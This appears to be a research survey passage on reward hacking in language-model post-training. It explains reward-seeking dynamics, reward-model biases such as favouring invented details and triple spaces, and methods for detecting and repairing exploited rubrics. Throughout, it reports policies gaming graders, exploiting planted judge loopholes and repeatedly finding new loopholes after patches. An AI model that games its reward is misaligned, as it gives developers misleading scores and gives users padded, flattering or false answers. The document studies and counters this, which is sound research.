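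If some training runs produce reward-seeking and others don't, the mix of training tasks may be part of the reason. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments (kinds of training task, each with its own way of scoring), such as reward-seeking.

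Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. In a single environment, the model can use all 10,000 to practice a trick that works only there. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 100 environments, the model can practice each local trick at most 100 times, but it can still use all 10,000 attempts to practice working out what the grader checks.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post from the same line of research, uses a toy model to compare reward-seeking with local skills by how well each scores at the start, how fast each improves with practice, and how much practice in one environment helps in others. In the simulations, reward-seeking could win even if it was very rare at first, provided there were enough different environments. The rarer it was, the more environments it needed.

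This result depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking scores better on average and that it transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do. The post also describes parts of the model as unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about the reward does not help a reward-seeking model with the same task.

One reader objected that reward-seeking may depend on skill at the particular task. A model that has worked out that its grader rewards correct proofs still has to be able to write one, and the extra reasoning about the grader may not be worthwhile. Another reader pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking, so varied training might produce more general competence instead of reward-seeking.

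It is also unclear what counts as variety for a chatbot. A developer may train on a million different prompts but score all the answers with one reward model. If that reward model scores long answers higher on almost every prompt, writing more is a strategy that works across environments, and the policy gains little by reasoning about its grader.

Fixed habits work less well when graders vary. Kimi K2's rubric bans disclaimers and some medical rubrics reward them, so no fixed habit scores well under both, but a policy that can detect which kind of rubric applies will do well under either. Replacing one biased reward model with many specialised graders could therefore weaken simple habits and strengthen reward-seeking. Nobody seems to have tested this yet.

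### Verbosity without beliefs

Models could produce most of the verbosity and flattery described in earlier sections without having any beliefs about their graders. Best-of-N sampling is the clearest case, because it yields more lists without training the model.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of change through simple arithmetic. Over a small amount of training:

change in a feature's average ≈ η × covariance of the feature with the reward

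This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The number η grows with the learning rate and the number of training steps. In the first section's example, 20% of answers contain a list and a list adds 0.2 points, so the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is 0.032. If η is 1, the share of answers with lists rises from 20% to about 23%.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to a policy that is just a table of probabilities, trained with GRPO. Traits that correlated with higher reward became more common and traits that correlated with lower reward became rarer, even though a table has no beliefs. The simulations all used the same reward and differed only in the trait's starting frequency and its correlation with quality.

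Developers can use the same idea to forecast the effects of editing a reward model. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) defines a feature's "price" as the average drop in score when only that feature is deleted from an answer. Its method needs only sample answers and their scores from the old and edited reward models. According to the paper, a higher price for formatting may also make answers longer, because longer answers often contain formatting. A policy can therefore move from one feature to another, as in bias substitution, even if it has learned nothing about its grader.

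The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests such forecasts on a larger scale. Its forecasts are based on how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. After fitting one constant on a single run, the Beam team predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. The same method predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards.

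These successes don't rule out reward-seeking. The equation describes which behaviours spread, whatever leads the model to produce them, and reward-seeking can also spread if it goes with higher scores. But the forecasts do show that beliefs about graders aren't needed to explain why answers got longer. The simpler explanation is therefore better for the verbosity of early chatbots, while the promise-breaking results for o3 are hard to explain without beliefs. Both explanations could apply to a single model, with old habits governing its chat style and reasoning about graders affecting how it handles coding tasks.

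A model could also have a broad habit that isn't about graders, such as a tendency to sound thorough, which would produce long answers, headers and jargon together. If a developer corrected the reward for one of these, the others might remain, and the developer could mistake this for reward-seeking.

### Experiments that could separate the two

The most useful experiments would change a model's information about its grader separately from its reward. If a developer stops rewarding lists without telling the model, both explanations predict that lists will decline as training continues. The predictions differ when the model gets information about a change before any reward has reinforced the new behavior.

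| Experiment | If the model has separate habits | If it follows its beliefs about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| One copy learns that graders reward short answers and users want long ones, and another copy learns the reverse | Both copies write answers of similar length | Each copy writes the length its grader supposedly rewards |
| The model learns that graders reward a feature it almost never uses | The feature stays rare | The feature appears without further training |
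| Several models train for equally long, some with one grader and others with many graders that have conflicting biases, and then take the first test | Variety makes no difference to the result | Models trained with more varied graders respond more strongly |

The first experiment would apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to ordinary chat. Researchers could repeat it with compliments instead of length, or with a feature unrelated to sounding thorough, to help rule out a single broad habit.

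In the second experiment, the model that Marks and colleagues built behaves as the last column predicts. In the rubric study by Wang, Hao and colleagues, some policies never learned to exploit a planted bonus, but this doesn't support the other column. Nobody had told those policies about the bonus, so even a strongly reward-seeking model would have had no information to act on.

Researchers can also look inside the model. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. If suppressing it also made the model's chat answers shorter and less flattering, that would be good evidence that the model writes long, flattering answers partly because of what it has learned about its grader.

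## How can a developer tell whether a bias was removed or only moved?

After a developer corrects a reward model for length, its scores on a fixed set of answers may no longer rise with word count. Lamparth and colleagues proved that this result is consistent with a clean fix, a shift to another bias or a loss of quality. To tell which has happened, the developer has to check how a policy behaves when optimised against the corrected reward model.

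### A checklist for corrected graders

Lamparth and colleagues turn their proofs into a checklist for anyone who claims to have removed a bias:

- Optimise a policy against the corrected grader, using best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run, and check whether its answers are better or worse than with the original grader.
- Measure which other features of the answers changed, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
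- Report the spread of the grader's scores before and after the correction, because a narrower spread weakens optimisation and can look like a cure.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.

They also advise ignoring differences between prompts' average scores when estimating a bias, since training only compares answers to the same prompt.

The second starting model matters because a policy can only exploit what it tries. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a judge built to accept any answer the policy hadn't put in a box, correct or not. A policy seeded with the habit of leaving out the box was exploiting this from step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. An unseeded policy wrote only 5 unboxed answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the judge. A developer who tested only the unseeded policy would have seen no sign of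 the loophole.

Running the test with best-of-N takes less compute but has the same weakness. If 5 in 76,800 answers are unboxed, best-of-64 would have an unboxed answer to choose from on about one prompt in 240. Unlike a long training run, best-of-N can't amplify a rare habit like this.

A corrected grader that passes the checklist may still have moved the policy towards a feature that nobody measured. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that their method compares only averages. Average confidence could stay at 80% while the policy becomes more confident in its wrong answers and less confident in its right ones. Their length penalty experiment used only one starting model, so it doesn't meet the checklist's standard.

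### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

A language model can help extend the list of features to track. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) describe the automated search behind the audit that found the preference for triple spaces. They applied it to Skywork-Llama-8B, which they call Skywork-V2-8B.

The search starts with a set of prompts on one topic. Several open models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model then reads the answers and their scores and suggests features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers don't tell it that they are looking for biases, so it won't just list the well-known ones.

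Next, another model rewrites answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward on average but the judge picks the version with the feature less than half the time. The language model then proposes variations on the most promising features, and the test repeats.

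The triple spaces came from a single typo in one of the sampled answers. The search reached them in four steps:

| Feature | Average change in reward | Judge prefers the version with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features weren't biases, because the reward model penalised them as much as the judge did. It took further variations for the search to find a flaw that the reward model rewarded.

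The reward model's preference for made-up quotations is more worrying. It appeared on questions about plausible events that never happened, so the researchers also tested the broader feature of giving specific but false details about the event. These details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a 93% chance that the invented version is preferred. The judge preferred that version in only 16% of pairs.

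The search produced candidate biases for only 7 of 20 topics, so it probably missed some. To estimate what it misses, the team planted known biases in a reward model, such as a bonus for answers that open with "Sure". The language model could suggest the planted feature even when random noise was much larger than the bonus. It did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the feature. These results are rough because each condition had only ten trials.

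More seriously, the search can't find a bias that the judge shares. In Soumik's audit, the closely related Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured markdown, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges chose flattering answers more often than people did. A search with such a judge could easily miss a reward model's preference for bullet points or compliments. The researchers checked the surviving candidates by hand, but this could only remove false alarms. To find shared biases, people would have to rate features that both the reward model and the judge favour.

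Searching the grader for biases can't show that a bias has moved, either. In the worked example by Lamparth and colleagues, the grader rewards confidence equally before and after the length correction, so a search would find the same bias both times. Yet only the policy trained with the corrected grader becomes more confident. The search does help a developer decide what to measure in the trained policy, though Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy point out that the policy may not learn to exploit some of the biases found.

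### Detecting an exploit from the training log

A developer can also look for exploits in the answers a policy writes during training, without first listing which features to check. To test this approach, researchers need training runs in which they know what the exploit is and when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues created such runs by planting biases in a rubric judge, as described earlier, and used the six runs in which the policy learned to exploit the bonus.

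They recorded each score with and without the bonus. They dated the start of an exploit to the first step at which the gap between the two scores and the feature's share among the highest-scoring answers each exceeded a threshold. Different thresholds give different dates, so they tried twelve combinations and used the most common result. The earliest exploit began at step 68 and the latest at step 478.

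The detection agent is a language model with tools for reading and analysing the training log. It has the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the size of the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a feature that the policy may be exploiting, counts how often that feature appears, and narrows down when the feature began to spread.

The comparison included Claude Code (a general-purpose coding agent) and two simpler monitors. The monitors read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately.

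| Detector | Exploits found | Total error in the starting step |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, using Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 steps |
| Claude Code, using Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 steps |
| Claude Code, using three Claude models | 6 of 6 with each | 269 to 420 steps |
| Simple monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 steps over three runs |
| Simple monitor with access to scores | 3 of 6 | 300 steps over three runs |

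The detection agent was off by an average of 20 steps per run. Seeing the scores didn't help the simple monitors, so comparing answers over time seems to matter more. A closing sentence that praises the answer looks harmless in a single answer, but stands out when it appears in most late answers and hardly any early ones.

These results don't show that the agent would work as an early warning. It read the logs after training had finished, so it could use late answers in which the exploit was obvious. All six runs contained an exploit, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Each run had only one planted bias, while an ordinary judge has several that overlap. The agent doesn't propose repairs.

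The same runs show why a general benchmark is a poor substitute for this kind of inspection. After training on instruction-following tasks with a bonus for self-praise, the policy scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the habits the policies learned.

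### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, they show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

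Suppose the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it. The gap of −0.3 means the policy is less likely to write these answers without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes to satisfy the rubric.

In the four main runs, the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the scores from the panel of three stronger judges, and it peaked within 100 steps of when those scores peaked. The training reward kept rising until the end of each run or close to it, so a developer could not have used it to decide when to stop. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped improving partway through training. This was probably because the policy had begun to write text that the verifier wrongly rewarded but that differed from what the policy would write to satisfy the rubric.

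This makes the gap an easily obtained signal for when to stop training, though an error of 100 steps is large when quality can peak at step 200. The team trained only once in each setting. The test also doesn't identify the exploit.

The gap can't detect a fault in the rubric. With the strong verifier, the gap kept improving until the final checkpoint, even though the judges who saw no rubric mostly preferred the original model's medical answers. The policy had learned to satisfy the rubric, and the gap correctly reflected this. If a developer changes a rubric to remove one bias and the new rubric rewards another, the gap could therefore still improve.

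### Retraining the reward model on new answers

A developer who finds an exploit can repair the grader and train the policy again. The policy may then learn another exploit, so several teams have repeatedly updated the grader using the policy's latest answers.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions and a larger "gold" reward model labelled the answers. The team then trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it.

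Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. When the policy drifted far from its starting point, its gold score fell below zero in the first round but stayed above zero in the fourth.

The method of updating the reward model made a large difference. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds so far worked best, but required more compute each round. Averaging the reward models from different rounds took less compute but worked less well, at least when the models were small.

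Restarting each round from the original policy was also safest. When the team continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Repairing the grader therefore doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already learned to exploit it. But restarting also discards anything useful the policy has learned.

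The experiment used very small models, with 410 million parameters for the policy and at most 160 million for the reward models. The same gold model supplied the labels and measured success, so every round brought the reward model closer to the standard used in the test. Human raters who favour long answers would pass on that preference in every round.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

A rubric is easier to update than a reward model because a language model can edit it between training steps. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote after seeing the rubric. If the policy has exploited a criterion, a judge rewrites that criterion or adds one that forbids the exploit, and any answer that breaks the added criterion gets a reward of zero. If the judge finds no exploit, it looks for the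 most important difference in quality between the two answers and makes the rubric more demanding.

In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script and the rubric required "a script". The policy wrote Python code. The judge compared this with the reference answer and added a criterion that the script be for a broadcast.

Gemini 3 Pro judged the policy's answers against GPT-4.1's. With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general criteria against exploits delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate reached 47% at step 300 and was still improving.

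This is encouraging, but 300 steps covered the training prompts only about three times. A revised rubric took effect the next time its prompt came up, about 94 steps later, so most prompts had only two passes with a revised rubric. The experiment can't show whether the improvement would last for ten passes.

With the reference answers, stronger judges agreed with 95.2% of the decisions about whether the policy had exploited a criterion, compared with 65.3% without them. On InfoBench, a test of instruction following, leaving the rubric alone led to a score of 81.2. Repairing exploits led to 82.9 with reference answers and 77.4 without them. Wrongly deciding that the policy exploited a criterion does more harm than an ordinary marking error, because the criterion added in response can reduce a good answer's reward to zero.

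*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model change the scoring formula as well as the criteria. A new criterion against unsupported statistics, for example, may hardly lower an answer's overall score, so a separate penalty may work better. Every five training steps, the system proposes several changes, tests them on the same recent answers, and keeps the current criteria and formula if none of the changes helps. On writing tasks, exploits became more common with fixed rubrics and with methods that updated only the criteria. Exploits stayed rarer with EvoRS and declined as training continued.

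### Do the exploits run out?

Before training begins, a developer can have a model try to exploit the rubric as the policy might during training. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) have an adversary write an answer that scores as high as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't score at least 0.20 points higher, another step adds criteria that favour it, and the adversary tries again.

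Nearly 99% of the model-written rubrics failed the first attack. The system adopts a repair only if a fresh attack gains a smaller lead than the previous one, so a repair reduces the adversary's lead but may not eliminate it. If the adversary still wins, it has found a new loophole. The team stops after two rounds of repair and trains on all the tasks, including those the adversary can still exploit. Of the 12,147 exploits the system found, a third contained wrong content that no criterion penalised, and another third relied on loosely worded criteria.

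A policy trained on the repaired rubrics scored 10.9 points higher on a medical benchmark than one trained on unrepaired rubrics. But the system also improves how it writes new tasks and rubrics, and most of the gain came from parts of the system other than the adversary. Adding the adversary to a version that already had these improvements raised the score by only 2.7 points.

Longer runs of training and patching give little reason to expect that exploits will run out. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) continued both for 100 rounds in simulated settings, and the policy kept finding loopholes, some of which used the same mechanism as before in a less obvious form. Many patches banned the visible wording of an exploit without removing the reason it earned reward. For instance, a rubric that bans the phrase "I hope this helps" may still reward a different friendly closing.

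Frequent repairs also have drawbacks. CARE needs a reference answer for every prompt and a judge's comparison at every step, while the random dropout of criteria tested by Yang and colleagues needs no extra judge calls. Changing the reward too abruptly can disrupt training that is going well, and *AMARIS* (2026) includes this warning in its instructions to the model that edits its rubrics. That system keeps one set of criteria fixed and revises only a second set.

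A grader and a policy that keep adapting to each other can also end up making the same mistakes. Wang, Tian and colleagues therefore recommend tying the process to outside preferences. CARE's reference answers partly serve this purpose, but they come from another language model. A grader that learns from them may also learn that model's tendency to use lists or confident wording.

Each repair also creates a new grader, and Lamparth and colleagues warn that an unchecked repair can move a bias, which the next round has to correct. A win rate that rises from round to round doesn't rule this out, since the judge may favour the new feature too. A developer would have to measure length, confidence and sycophancy after every round, and keep each earlier policy for comparison.
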